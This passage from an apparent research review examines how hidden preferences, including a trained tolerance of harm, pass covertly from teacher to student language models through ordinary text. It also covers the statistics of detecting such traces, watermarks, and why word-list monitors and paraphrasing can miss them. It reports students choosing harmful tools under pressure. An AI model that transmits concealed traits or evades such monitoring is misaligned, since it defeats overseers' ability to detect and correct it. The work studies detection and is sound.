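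Ordinary writing supports the original pattern less clearly. *How people talk about each other* (2022) reports that language models were better than people at telling whether a tweet by a member of the US Congress was about someone on the writer's own side. However, the human judges saw only a small part of the test data, and the models may have relied on quirks of the dataset. A follow-up, *Counterfactual Probing for the Influence of Affect and Specificity on Intergroup Bias* (2023), tested whether such a model used the features that the linguistic intergroup bias suggests. Vague wording affected the model's judgements equally for positive and negative tweets, whereas the theory predicts opposite effects. Specific wording had no effect. The models could therefore detect a writer's relation to the subject, but using cues the theory didn't describe.

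The levels of abstraction also don't fully meet the definition of a choice point. "Anna is kind" claims more than "Anna gave a stranger her umbrella", so a biased writer may be changing the message as well as the wording.

### Nouns, pronouns and lies

The studies so far concern attitudes towards the thing being described. A hidden preference for owls would have to show in text about something else, so research on general habits of style is more relevant. One such habit is the use of nouns, which can be even more abstract than adjectives, according to work summarised in *Language of Responsibility* (Bilewicz, Stefaniak et al., 2017). For example, "she is an athlete" suggests a more fixed identity than "she is athletic".

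Aleksandra Cichocka and colleagues (2016) proposed in *On the Grammar of Politics* that conservatives prefer nouns because nouns convey stability and certainty. In a Polish study, socially conservative participants preferred nouns more than others did, and a personal need for structure accounted for the link. A study in Arabic found a similar preference when participants composed sentences, and more conservative American presidents used a larger share of nouns in major speeches. Because the pattern appeared in three languages, a quirk of English grammar is unlikely to explain it. However, the presidential result is weak evidence about how a person's politics affects their grammar, since there have been few presidents and they have speechwriters.

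The psychologist James Pennebaker and his colleagues developed a program that counts how often a text uses function words (grammatical words such as "I", "the" and "but") and broad classes of content words. In *Lying Words* (2003), Matthew Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues used these counts to distinguish true from false accounts in five samples. They classified 67% correctly when the topic was constant and 61% overall. Liars referred less to themselves and to others, and used more negative emotion words. *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?*, a 2015 meta-analysis of 44 studies by Valerie Hauch and colleagues, supported several of these differences, but they were small overall and varied with the kind of event, the writer's motivation and the amount of interaction.

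Narcissism has almost no correlation with how often people say "I", although many assume that narcissists say it more. Angela Carey and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited*, tested this with 4,811 people in English and German and found a correlation of 0.02. Antonis Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2022), in *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, combined studies of five major personality traits. Word counts explained about 5% of the variation in how people rated themselves, but nearly 40% of the variation in how observers rated them. Style seems to shape readers' impressions of writers far more than it reflects how writers see themselves.

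### From a group average to one speaker

A real difference between groups can still be a poor guide to any one individual. Suppose that a program recognises 67% of lies and 67% of true statements, and that 50 of 1,000 statements are lies. It would flag about 34 lies and 314 true statements, so only about one in ten flagged statements would be a lie.

More text from the same person can help, but twenty uses of "I" in a diary entry are mostly due to the genre. The drop from 67% to 61% in Newman and colleagues' study also suggests that topic can obscure differences in style.

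A better approach is to compare statements by the same person. In *A Personal Model of Trumpery*, Sophie van der Zee and colleagues (2022) built a model of the differences between Donald Trump's accurate and inaccurate tweets, as judged by fact-checkers. The model classified 74% of new tweets correctly, five percentage points better than models from earlier research. The comparison held the author and the medium constant, much as a reference model does in studies of language models, but it required several hundred tweets that had already been fact-checked.

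### Why a language model may differ

The link between nouns and conservatism across people may come from a shared cause, such as the need for structure that Cichocka and colleagues measured, upbringing, or profession. Making one writer more conservative might therefore not add nouns to that writer's prose. Similarly, training a model to favour conservative policies might change its answers about policy without changing anything that corresponds to those causes.

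A model has also learned from many writers and can imitate most of them on request, so its use of nouns may depend mainly on the genre and the character it has been told to play. People adapt their style to a role as well. Bilewicz and colleagues report that in the records of the Nuremberg trials, defence lawyers used more concrete language and prosecutors tended to use more abstract language. The abstractness of a lawyer's language would therefore mostly indicate which side the lawyer represented, rather than personal conviction. A system prompt can change a model's role from one conversation to the next.

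A language model could also reproduce the human link between conservatism and noun use through imitation. If conservative writers in the training text use more nouns, a model trained to express conservative opinions might adopt their grammar along with their views. This is more plausible for politics, where the training text contains many writers on each side, than for an invented preference that no recognisable group of writers holds. To test it, a researcher could train two copies of a model on opposite political opinions, give them the same role, reader and non-political topic, and compare how many nouns they use.

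## Mathematical limits: how much one position can reveal

Comparing two models' wording, such as by counting nouns, can detect a real difference only if the models write enough text to distinguish it from chance. The amount needed depends on how strong the preference is and how much choice the models have at each position.

### A preference as a small tilt

Suppose the reference model gives token v the probability p(v) at some position, and the model with a preference gives it

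p′(v) = p(v) exp(e·s(v)) / Z

The score s(v) measures how well token v fits the preference, e is the strength of the preference, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. With e = 0.2, a token that scores 1 gains 22% in weight relative to a token that scores 0, because exp(0.2) is 1.22. If the two tokens were equally likely before, the odds between them become 55 to 45. The product e·s(v) corresponds to V(a), the preference term added earlier to the rule for choosing among paraphrases.

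The formula suits language models because adding e·s(v) to the logit of each token v has exactly this effect at temperature 1. A steering vector, which is a direction added to a model's internal activations, would have the same effect if it were added just before the last layer. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026) describes a theory in which an instruction to love owls also shifts log-probabilities roughly linearly. At a single position, though, a suitable set of scores can turn one distribution into nearly any other, so the formula is restrictive only if we also assume that e is small and that the scores reflect the preference.

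The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how much evidence one token provides, on average, about which model wrote it. It is the average of log(p′(v)/p(v)) over the tokens that the tilted model would write. Let μ be the mean of s(v) under p and σ² its variance. For small e, log Z is about eμ + e²σ²/2, and the average score under p′ is about μ + eσ². Therefore

D = e × (average score under p′) − log Z
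≈ e(μ + eσ²) − eμ − e²σ²/2
= e²σ²/2

Raising every token's score by the same amount changes no probabilities, so the mean score drops out and only the variance matters. A position therefore reveals something about the preference only if its likely options differ in how well they fit it.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same quantity in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They wanted to detect, from only the first token of its answers, whether a company had quietly changed the model behind a paid service. They prove that the difficulty of detecting a small change depends on a single number, which for a language model is the variance of the logit changes under p divided by the square of the temperature.

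The scores at a forced position have almost no variance, whatever the preference. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the top token has probability q of at least one half, the variance cannot exceed q(1 − q). In the earlier example, where the model completes "metal" with 99.7% probability, a tilt of 0.2 can yield at most 0.00006 nats. An even choice can yield 0.005 nats, over 80 times as much.

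### How many choices a test needs

The most efficient test sums log(p′(v)/p(v)) over all tokens in the text. This sum is the log-likelihood ratio, and the observer attributes the text to the tilted model if it exceeds a threshold. After n independent choices that each provide D nats, the sum averages about nD if the tilted model wrote the text and −nD if the reference model did. Its variance is about 2nD either way. By the central limit theorem, the sum is approximately normal when n is large.

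If the observer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss, each average must lie 1.645 standard deviations from the threshold. Setting nD = 1.645√(2nD) gives n ≈ 5.41/D. More generally,

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² / (e²σ²)

where z_α and z_β are the normal quantiles for the two accepted risks. Chauvin and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for repeated answers to one prompt and show that no test can do better.

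The table applies this to four invented positions with e = 0.2.

| Position | Probabilities | Entropy | Divergence | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice, one word fits the preference | 50%, 50% | 0.69 nats | 0.005 nats | 1,080 |
| Nearly forced choice, one word fits | 99%, 1% | 0.06 nats | 0.0002 nats | 27,000 |
| Even choice, both words fit equally | 50%, 50% | 0.69 nats | 0 | No number is enough |
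| Four words, only the rarest fits | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1.28 nats | 0.0018 nats | 3,000 |

The first row is easy to check by counting. In 1,080 even choices, the reference model would write a given word about 540 times and the tilted model about 594 times. Chance typically moves either count by about 16, so a threshold of 567 would misclassify each model roughly 5% of the time.

A position needs entropy to reveal a preference, but the last two rows show why entropy is not sufficient. The position with four options has the highest entropy in the table, yet it reveals less than an even choice between two words because the preference affects only an option that the model rarely picks. When both options fit equally well, as with including or omitting "that", the choice reveals nothing.

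The approximation is rougher for the nearly forced choice. With the exact probabilities, the test needs about 25,000 choices if the preference favours the rare word and about 30,000 if it favours the common one. The strength of the preference matters more than this difference, since halving e quadruples the number of choices needed.

These figures count choices that the preference affects, not tokens. Suppose a fifth of all positions are open, and the preference affects the choice at one in ten of those. Then it takes about 54,000 tokens, or roughly 40,000 English words, to collect 1,080 such choices.

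### When choices depend on each other

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) point out in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that most natural language has correlated tokens and uneven entropy. If the observer scores each token given all the text before it, the average evidence from each position still adds up exactly. But one choice can settle later ones, for instance when a model keeps repeating a word. In the extreme case, where the first choice in every group of ten fixes the other nine, the observer needs 10,800 positions to get 1,080 independent choices.

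Research on watermarks has produced general results about this. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider builds into a model's text to recognise it later. *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (2024) considers a text of T tokens in which dependence reaches back at most n tokens. The probability of missing the watermark still falls exponentially, but the guaranteed exponent grows in proportion to T/n instead of T.

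*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses an older theorem that covers longer dependence, provided the text's statistical properties stay stable. Under some technical conditions, the log-likelihood ratio per token settles at a fixed average. If that average is positive, the errors vanish as the text grows. A total log-likelihood ratio that grows ever more slowly does not guarantee that the errors vanish.

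Dependence between tokens can also hide a trace from an observer who only counts individual words. Li and colleagues give an example with two binary tokens that always match under one secret key and always differ under another. Each token alone looks like a fair coin toss under either key, but the pair identifies the key with certainty. A preference could similarly affect which words occur together without changing how often each word occurs.

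### Why a small tilt changes the top word only at near-ties

Many experiments compare only each model's most probable token. If the preference is weak, these tokens can differ only where the reference model gives its top two tokens nearly equal probabilities.

Suppose the tilt changes the log-odds between any two tokens by at most 0.2. Let a be the reference model's top token and b the tilted model's. The tilt must have closed the whole gap between them, so p(a) was at most 1.22 times p(b). Since the two probabilities add up to no more than 1,

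p(a) ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55

Entropy is never lower than the surprisal of the most probable token, which here is at least −log₂ 0.55, or 0.86 bits. The lowest entropy actually possible here is 0.99 bits (0.69 nats), when a has 55% of the probability and b has 45%.

In the mathematical solutions that Wang, Yu and colleagues measured, at most a fifth of tokens had enough entropy to meet this condition. A tilt of at most 0.2 could change the top token only within that fifth, and only where the leading candidates were nearly tied. The disagreement that Tang and Yen found at about 2% of positions is compatible with either a small tilt of this kind or a strong preference that affects only a few words.

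A position can have high entropy without a near-tie between the top tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 50% and fifty others have 1% each. The entropy is 3.8 bits, but a tilt of 0.2 raises a favoured 1% token to only about 1.2%, so the top token stays the same.

Lowering the temperature sharpens the contrast between ties and forced positions. Halving it doubles the effective tilt. At an even choice, the odds stay even, so the number of choices needed to detect the tilt falls from 1,080 to 270. At the 99-to-1 choice, the rare word becomes so much rarer that the number rises from 27,000 to about 660,000. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become undetectable wherever one token leads, while almost any change becomes easy to detect where two tokens are exactly tied.

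The researchers turned this result into a monitoring method. They tried 20,000 short prompts on each of nine open models and found between 105 and 1,182 per model for which the first token of the answer varied even at temperature zero. They then monitored five of these prompts, sampling each three times per check. The method could often detect a single step of additional training, with a score of 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

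Ties were specific to a model. A prompt that produced a tie in one company's copy of a model was more likely to produce one in another company's copy of the same model (odds ratio 2.40), but there was almost no association between different models (1.07). These prompts were arbitrary, so choices of wording in ordinary prose may carry over better between models, but the result is a reason not to use one model to locate another's near-ties. The method also lets a tester choose the most revealing prompts and repeat them, which a reader of finished text cannot do.

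### A comparison with text watermarks

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes a watermark that is a tilt. Before each token, the software uses the preceding token to select a pseudo-random "green" part of the vocabulary and adds a constant to the logits of the green tokens. A detector that can reconstruct the selection then counts the green tokens in the text. With a constant of 2, ten times the tilt in the examples here, it recognised 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages at a false-alarm rate of about 3 in 100,000. Most of the passages it missed had low entropy, typically because the model was reproducing memorised text.

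Other watermarks leave the model's probabilities unchanged and only link the random draw to a secret key. Entropy strictly limits how well these can be detected. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, proves that for a detector with error rates of at most δ, the minimum number of tokens is log(1/(4δ)) divided by the average entropy per token. With 5% errors and an average entropy of 0.1 nats, the minimum is about 16 tokens. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) notes that such a watermark has no statistical power if the model is deterministic. Longer texts make detection easier, as they do with a hidden preference. According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), one early scheme requires a total surprisal that grows only with the square root of a passage's length, so a passage four times as long can have half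 the surprisal per token.

A hidden preference more closely resembles the watermark that changes probabilities, so the strict limit doesn't apply to it. *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared several watermarks on a Llama 2 model. The paper's own watermark, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, needed an average of 15 tokens to be detected at temperature 1 and 60.5 at temperature 0.3, and could not work at temperature 0. The watermark from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which changes the probabilities, needed 136 tokens at temperature 1 but only 65 at temperature 0. A preference can likewise leave a trace in text generated without random sampling if it is strong enough to change which token is most likely, or if the top tokens are nearly tied often enough.

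Watermark detectors have a large advantage, however, because they use a key that identifies which tokens the tilt favours at every position. Someone looking for a hidden preference has to guess which tokens it favours.

### Strong preferences

A strong preference can override a confident prediction. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version of their watermark that forbids half the vocabulary at each step. After "Barack", it may forbid "Obama", even though the model is almost certain of that word. Entropy before the tilt is then a poor predictor of where the trace will appear, and the formula e²σ²/2 no longer holds.

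For example, a log-odds shift of 4.6 turns a 99-to-1 choice into an even one. The formula predicts 0.1 nats per choice, but the true divergence is 1.6 nats. Five such choices are enough for a test with less than 5% error of each kind. The observer checks whether the rare word appears at least once, which has a probability of 97% under the tilted model and 4.9% under the reference model. Readers might notice a preference this strong without a test, because unexpected words would keep appearing.

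Real preferences may also be stronger at some positions than at others. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) examined thousands of filtered outputs from Qwen models instructed to love owls or to give malicious responses. For each token, it compared the log-probability under the trait instructions with that under neutral ones. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67% of the total absolute difference in the owl outputs and 71% in the malicious ones. Short outputs raise these shares because five tokens make up more of the text, but the figures are still evidence against an equal tilt at every position.

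A trace is easier to detect when the same total tilt is concentrated in fewer choices, because evidence grows roughly with the square of the tilt. One even choice with a tilt of 1 provides more than four times as much evidence as five even choices with a tilt of 0.2 each. An observer who looked only at the average tilt would overestimate how much text the test needs.

### What the observer doesn't know

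A comparison of top tokens can miss a tilt. If the reference model gives two words 60% and 40%, a tilt of 0.2 towards the second changes this to 55% and 45%. The top word is the same, so greedy decoding would produce identical text. With sampling, this position reveals almost as much as an even choice, and a test would need about 1,130 such choices. This agrees with Nief and colleagues' suggestion that some preferences pass to a student only through lower-ranked tokens.

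The sample sizes so far also assume that the observer knows s, the list of words that the preference favours and how much it favours each one. An observer with 1,000 candidate preferences must set a much stricter threshold for each to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. If the true preference is among the candidates, the number of even choices needed rises from 1,080 to about 3,060. If the observer guesses the scores and the guesses have a correlation of r with the true ones, the number of choices needed grows by a factor of 1/r², so a correlation of 0.5 requires four times as many.

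Identifying a preference also takes more text than detecting that something has shifted the wording. Li and colleagues simulated a binary watermark that raised the probability of one symbol from 50% to 58% at positions determined by a secret key. With 4,096 possible keys and 1,400 symbols, a detector recognised 99% of the marked texts but identified the right key for only 28%. With 2,200 symbols, that rose to only 55%. The text needed to find the key grows with the logarithm of the number of keys, so searching a long list of candidates requires relatively little extra text, provided the list contains the right key.

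Without a reference model, an observer may not know which positions are open. Lattimore considers a watermarked text in which a small share β of the positions are choices between equally likely options and the rest are forced. A detector that treats all positions alike needs a number of tokens proportional to 1/β², ignoring logarithmic factors. If it can use a rough reference model to identify which positions to ignore, it needs a number proportional to 1/β. With one open position in a hundred, that could make the required text up to a hundred times shorter.

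A reference model is much less safe for judging whether the wording has shifted. Suppose it gives a word a 50% probability, but a perfectly matched model without the preference would write the word 52.5% of the time. That error is 0.1 in log-odds, half the size of the tilt in the examples. Over 1,080 choices, the matched model would write the word 567 times on average, which is the test's threshold, so the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 50%. A longer text would not reduce the error, and it would make a false alarm more likely because the test would detect the mismatch between the two models more reliably.

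## Experiments that compare two models word by word

Researchers who train a preference into a model can run both models on the same text, which an outside observer cannot do. This lets them look for the divergence tokens directly instead of guessing which words the preference favours. Tang and Yen credit the term "divergence tokens" to Simon Schrodi and colleagues, who studied number lists, and apply the method to worked solutions written mostly in ordinary prose.

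### Finding the divergence tokens

The two teachers are the copies of Qwen3-32B that learned opposite endings to 22 short scenarios. During training, the procedure repeatedly disturbed each copy's internal activations to push it toward the opposite endings, so that it would learn the intended ones more firmly. The comparison has four steps.

1. Each teacher answers the same science and mathematics questions with step-by-step reasoning. The software samples at a temperature of 0.6, so a teacher doesn't always write its most probable token.
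2. Tang and Yen keep a question only if both teachers, the original model and a control copy trained on neutral statements each answer it correctly at least once. Of 16,364 questions, 6,943 remain, with one correct solution from each teacher.
3. They feed each finished solution back to both teachers and record the token that each ranks first at every position, given the same preceding text.
4. A token counts as a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the solution ranks it first and the other teacher ranks a different token first.

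The third step is essential because, if the two teachers each wrote their own text, their sentences would diverge after one early difference, and comparing their tenth words would be meaningless.

The table applies the rule to three invented positions in a solution by the harm-accepting teacher.

| Text so far | Token written | Harm-accepting teacher's top choice | Harm-avoiding teacher's top choice | Divergence token? |
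|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The heat will" | "spread" | "spread" | "travel" | Yes |
| "The heat will spread through the" | "metal" | "metal" | "metal" | No |
| "because the rod is" | "long" | "thin" | "long" | No |

The teachers disagree about "long" too, but that word doesn't count because sampling picked a token that the writer did not rank first. Like any comparison of top tokens, the rule also misses changes in probability that leave the top token the same.

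The 2% of tokens that diverge amount to roughly 11 in a 550-token solution. The share was much higher in the earlier number lists. Tang and Yen suggest that many positions in a list of numbers have several plausible continuations, whereas two teachers who agree on the answer to a physics problem have few opportunities to differ in the steps leading to it. That would fit the claim that preferences show up where a model has a choice of tokens, though the two studies also used different models and tokenizers, which could also explain the difference.

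The two teachers have opposite preferences, so neither is a reference model for the other. A divergence token shows that they differ but not which of them moved away from the original model. The harm-accepting teacher was also trained for 24 passes through the scenarios and the harm-avoiding one for 30, and this difference could change their wording for reasons unrelated to harm.

### Leaving the diverging positions out of training

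A student learns from a solution by adjusting its weights to make each token more probable given the text before it. To test whether the divergence tokens matter, Tang and Yen trained new students that skipped this adjustment at those tokens. The tokens stayed in the text, so the students still used them as context for later tokens. As a control, other students skipped the adjustment at an equal number of tokens chosen at random from those where the teachers agreed.

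The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each student avoided harm on ManagerBench, the benchmark of management decisions.

| Student model | Positions skipped | Taught by harm-avoiding teacher | Taught by harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 59% | 31% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58% | 31% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Diverging | 51% | 32% | 19.6 |
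| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 52% | 28% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 54% | 28% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Diverging | 46% | 37% | 9.5 |

Skipping the diverging positions removed 59% of the gap for Granite and 29% for Qwen, without significantly changing any student's accuracy on unseen exam questions. Skipping random positions did not reduce the gap.

The result for Granite is much firmer than the one for Qwen. Tang and Yen repeated the training with nothing skipped, using two more random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the trained add-on. The gap ranged from 18.7 to 27.7 points for Qwen and from 16.7 to 23.5 for Granite, and the runs in the table had the largest gap for both models. Granite's 9.5 is far below its range, but Qwen's 19.6 is within its range. The random-exclusion run stayed at 27.1, which makes chance a less likely explanation for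 Qwen but doesn't rule it out.

Even for Granite, a significant gap remained. The rest of the preference must have reached the students through positions that the rule does not cover, such as those where the teachers have the same top token but give it different probabilities. Tang and Yen note that the same intervention largely suppressed transfer through number lists. However, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* that most of the effect survived when they skipped only the first diverging token in each list.

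The students' preference also appeared, less clearly, when they acted as agents. PropensityBench puts an agent under growing pressure while the permitted tool keeps failing and a harmful one is available. When the harmful tool had an openly harmful name, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher chose it in 75% of the scenarios in which it used any tool, compared with 68% for the student of the harm-avoiding teacher. For Qwen the figures were 31% and 26%. However, which Granite student has the higher rate depends on whether scenarios that a model abandoned count as safe, and the two Qwen students differed more in how often they used any tool (37% and 17% of scenarios). On two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the teacher made no consistent difference. The students seem to have acquired a way of weighing harm against goals rather than a general readiness to do harm.

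The difference between the Qwen students remained after Tang and Yen trained them to prefer safer answers. The student taught by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 39% of scenarios, compared with 52% for the student taught by the original model.

### Which words diverge

Neither teacher's forty most frequent divergence tokens include a word about harm or safety. Most are grammatical words, punctuation and formatting. Tang and Yen sorted all tokens into three classes and calculated the ratio of each class's divergence rate to the average for that teacher's tokens. A ratio above 1 means the class diverges more often than average.

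| Kind of token | Harm-accepting: share that diverges | Ratio to average | Harm-avoiding: share that diverges | Ratio to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 0.9% | 0.47 | 1.1% | 0.56 |
| Function words | 2.5% | 1.26 | 4.5% | 2.26 |
| Content words | 3.0% | 1.49 | 1.5% | 0.74 |

Half of the harm-avoiding teacher's divergence tokens are function words. Of its uses of "the", 7.9% are divergence tokens, as are 12.1% of its uses of "a", compared with only 0.4% of the harm-accepting teacher's uses of "the". The harm-avoiding teacher also writes "the" more often, about 22 times per solution compared with 18. The contrast in the table may therefore come from a single difference of style, with the harm-accepting teacher starting phrases with a content word where the harm-avoiding teacher starts them with "the". Tang and Yen's tables can't confirm this because they list the token that a teacher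 wrote but not the other teacher's alternative.

A stricter count includes only tokens that the original model would not have ranked first either. The harm-avoiding teacher's function words still stand out in this count, with a ratio of 2.16. The harm-accepting teacher's content words and function words have almost equal ratios, about 1.4, so its leaning toward content words is less robust.

Some differences concern only layout. The token that combines a full stop with a paragraph break occurs 31,906 times in the harm-accepting teacher's solutions and 7,540 times in the other teacher's. Tolerating a risk of injury is no obvious reason to start new paragraphs, so the difference is probably a side effect of training.

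Tang and Yen conclude that the signal attaches to particular occurrences of a word rather than to the word itself. A list of suspicious words would therefore not be enough to detect it. In the harm-accepting teacher's solutions, "how" diverges in 35% of its occurrences and "spread" in 38%. At the remaining occurrences of "how", the rule finds no divergence, and the word doesn't help identify which teacher wrote it.

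However, the word itself also matters. Neither "how" nor "spread" ever diverges in the harm-avoiding teacher's solutions. We would expect this if the harm-accepting teacher boosted "spread" everywhere, changing the top choice only where a competing word was close enough. The boost would have to be fairly large, because a weak one can change the top word only at near-ties, and 38% of the places where "spread" occurs are unlikely to be near-ties.

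The words may come from the teachers' training. The table lists the five words that Tang and Yen found to differ most in each direction, next to matching phrases from the endings that each teacher learned to write. Tang and Yen do not make this comparison.

| Word | Diverges in harm-accepting solutions | Diverges in harm-avoiding solutions | Phrase from that teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|
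| spread | 38% | 0% | "treat spread harm as lighter" |
| how | 35% | 0% | "point to how often I was used" |
| rather | 29% | 0% | None |
| round | 28% | 0% | "round the risk down" |
| highlights | 28% | 0% | "highlight its risks" |
| hold | 0% | 39% | "hold the change" |
| re | 0% | 27% | None |
| outcome | 1% | 28% | "points away from the outcome" |
| held | 0% | 24% | "hold myself to the same standard" |
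| alone | 0% | 24% | "decide on the harm alone" |

Eight of the ten words occur in the endings that the teacher learned, and none occur in the endings that the other teacher learned. This count includes "highlight" and "hold", which match in other forms. "How" could match by coincidence, but "spread", "round", "hold" and "alone" are less common. Some vocabulary from 22 sentences about risk seems to have carried over into the teachers' writing about physics and chemistry.

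If so, part of the trace reflects how the model acquired the preference rather than the preference itself. A third model, trained on different sentences to accept harm, might diverge on different words, and a monitor that looks for "spread" would miss it. This explanation can't apply in the same way to a teacher that was only instructed to love owls, since nobody trained it on sentences about owls.

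### Paraphrased solutions

Another model's paraphrase should disrupt a signal that depends on exact word choice. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase all the solutions, leaving only the final-answer line unchanged. They then trained new students on the paraphrased solutions that were still correct.

The preference persisted in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. For Granite students, the gap between the two teachers was 23.5 points without rewriting, 22.2 when Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the solutions, 14.7 when Ministral-8B did, and 7.3 when Granite itself did. The rewriters also added their own influence. Every Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm more often than untrained Granite did, by 3 to 9 points.

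Tang and Yen tested whether the divergence tokens survived the rewriting. They ran the two teachers again on the solutions Qwen2.5-7B had rewritten, and checked how often words from the original diverging positions were also divergence tokens in the rewritten version.

| Words selected from the original solution | Diverge after rewriting: harm-accepting teacher | Diverge after rewriting: harm-avoiding teacher |
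|---|---|---|
| Words at diverging positions | 63% | 66% |
| Same words, at positions where the teachers agreed | 38% | 55% |
| Random words, at positions where the teachers agreed | 6% | 12% |

The large difference between the top and bottom rows shows that the teachers tend to disagree about the same words before and after a paraphrase. It is much less clear whether they disagree at the same occurrences of those words, because Tang and Yen matched words by spelling, not position. An "a" where the teachers disagreed in the first sentence of the original could match an "a" in the last sentence of the rewrite.

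The middle row also understates how often the same words diverge. When a solution contained no other occurrence of a word, Tang and Yen substituted a random one. They did this for 41% of the selected positions in the harm-accepting teacher's solutions and 20% in the other teacher's. If those substitutes diverged as rarely as the words in the bottom row, the true figures for the same words would be about 60% and 66%, almost identical to the top row. The paraphrase test therefore suggests that certain words in certain solutions tend to diverge, but it adds little to the evidence from "how" and "spread" that particular occurrences matter.

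The rewriting may also have been light. More than 90% of the selected words still appeared somewhere in the new version, although a word like "the" would appear in almost any paragraph.

In another experiment, the students, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite, wrote their own solutions and saw no text by the teachers. One of the teachers scored each token by the probability it assigned to it, and training moved the student toward text with higher probability under that teacher. With the harm-accepting teacher as scorer, Qwen avoided harm in 28% of scenarios and Granite in 33%, compared with 36% and 43% when the harm-avoiding teacher did the scoring. With the original model as scorer, the figures were 36% and 40%, so most of the difference came from the harm-accepting teacher. A teacher's probabilities can thus carry a preference even over words the teacher did not write, but someone with only the finished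 text cannot see those probabilities.

### Preferences for an answer letter

A preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions has almost no meaning, which makes it a useful contrast to a tolerance of harm. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether such a preference passes from teacher to student in eight models. It did in seven, though the effect ranged from less than 0.2 to roughly 10 percentage points.

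In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its size, too small to distinguish from noise. This is closer to the near-complete suppression in number lists than to the partial reduction that Tang and Yen found. The comparison is rough, because a shift of at most ten points is harder to distinguish from noise after a reduction than a gap of more than twenty points.

The internal geometry of the model's tokens predicted which letters would transfer most strongly. A theory of traces should make predictions like this, but this one relies on access to the model and does not draw on how people choose words.

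In Phi-3-medium, the researchers also found an internal representation of the letter preference that they could control, but the model's choice of letters did not reflect it. The absence of a preference in a model's answers therefore does not prove that the model inherited none.

### How the predictions about wording hold up

Theories of how speakers choose among wordings predict that optional words, near-synonyms and connectives should be open positions, while formulas, numbers and obligatory grammar should not. Tang and Yen's word lists allow a rough comparison with this prediction, although their study was not designed to test it.

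Symbols diverge about half as often as the average token. In the harm-accepting teacher's solutions, the connective "because" diverges in 11% of its occurrences, more than five times that teacher's average. In the harm-avoiding teacher's solutions, "determine", which often has "find" as an alternative, diverges in 11% of its occurrences, and "that" diverges in 8%, about four times the average.

The figure for "that" supports the theory of optional words less than it seems to, because it covers every use of the word, including those where English requires it, as in "that force is zero". The theory should also predict a clear difference between "that" and "the", which writers can seldom simply omit, yet the two diverge almost exactly as often. The theory could still be right about where the models diverge if the harm-avoiding teacher writes "the force" where the other writes a symbol or a plural.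 But the choice would then be between two ways of building a phrase, which wouldn't show up in a count of single words.

These theories of speech don't cover formatting, yet bold type and paragraph breaks are among the most frequent divergence tokens. A version for written text would have to include layout, where many options suit the same message equally well and ease of retrieval plays no role.

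The theories also do not explain why the two teachers lean in different directions. The vocabulary of the training sentences may account for some of the content words, but these experiments offer no comparable explanation for the function words.

### Entropy where two models disagree

Measuring entropy at the diverging positions would be the most direct test of whether they are open. Tang and Yen did not do this, and no such measurement appears in the abstract of the answer-letter study. It would take little extra work, because the probabilities that identify a teacher's top token also determine the entropy.

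The closest measurements come from pairs of models that differ in skill rather than preference. *R2R* (2025) compares a small reasoning model with a large one over 7.6 million tokens. The small model's entropy was on average 3.8 times as high where the two diverged as it was elsewhere. This supports using entropy to find where models diverge, but a weak model is probably unsure at exactly the steps it is likely to get wrong, and a preference may not follow the same pattern.

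*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which is closer to comparing two copies of one model. After one training method, the model's predictions were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions, and the changes were concentrated where the original model had high entropy. After another method, which set looser limits on each update, predictions were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions, but the changed positions included many where the original model had low entropy. Ordinary training on example texts changed more positions than reinforcement learning did, again mostly those with high entropy. The relation between entropy and divergence therefore depends on the training method, even when the training has the same purpose.

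The study also found, as Tang and Yen did, that how much the models differ on a word depends on its context. "The" was one of the most frequent words at positions where the two models diverged strongly, but they hardly differed at the great majority of its occurrences.

Entropy can be a poor guide to where two models differ. *TIP* (2026) gives examples in which a student model has low entropy but its probabilities are far from those of a better teacher, so a search limited to high-entropy positions would skip them. Two models can also have high entropy at a position where their probabilities are identical. In *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2026) had a student attempt 40 competition problems, eight times each, while a teacher supplied the tokens at selected positions. When they selected positions by how far the two models' probabilities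 differed, the teacher supplied about 9% of the tokens and the pair solved 60.3% of the problems, compared with 60.6% for the teacher alone. The pair solved 50.0% when they selected positions by the student's entropy and 37.2% when they used the teacher's entropy.

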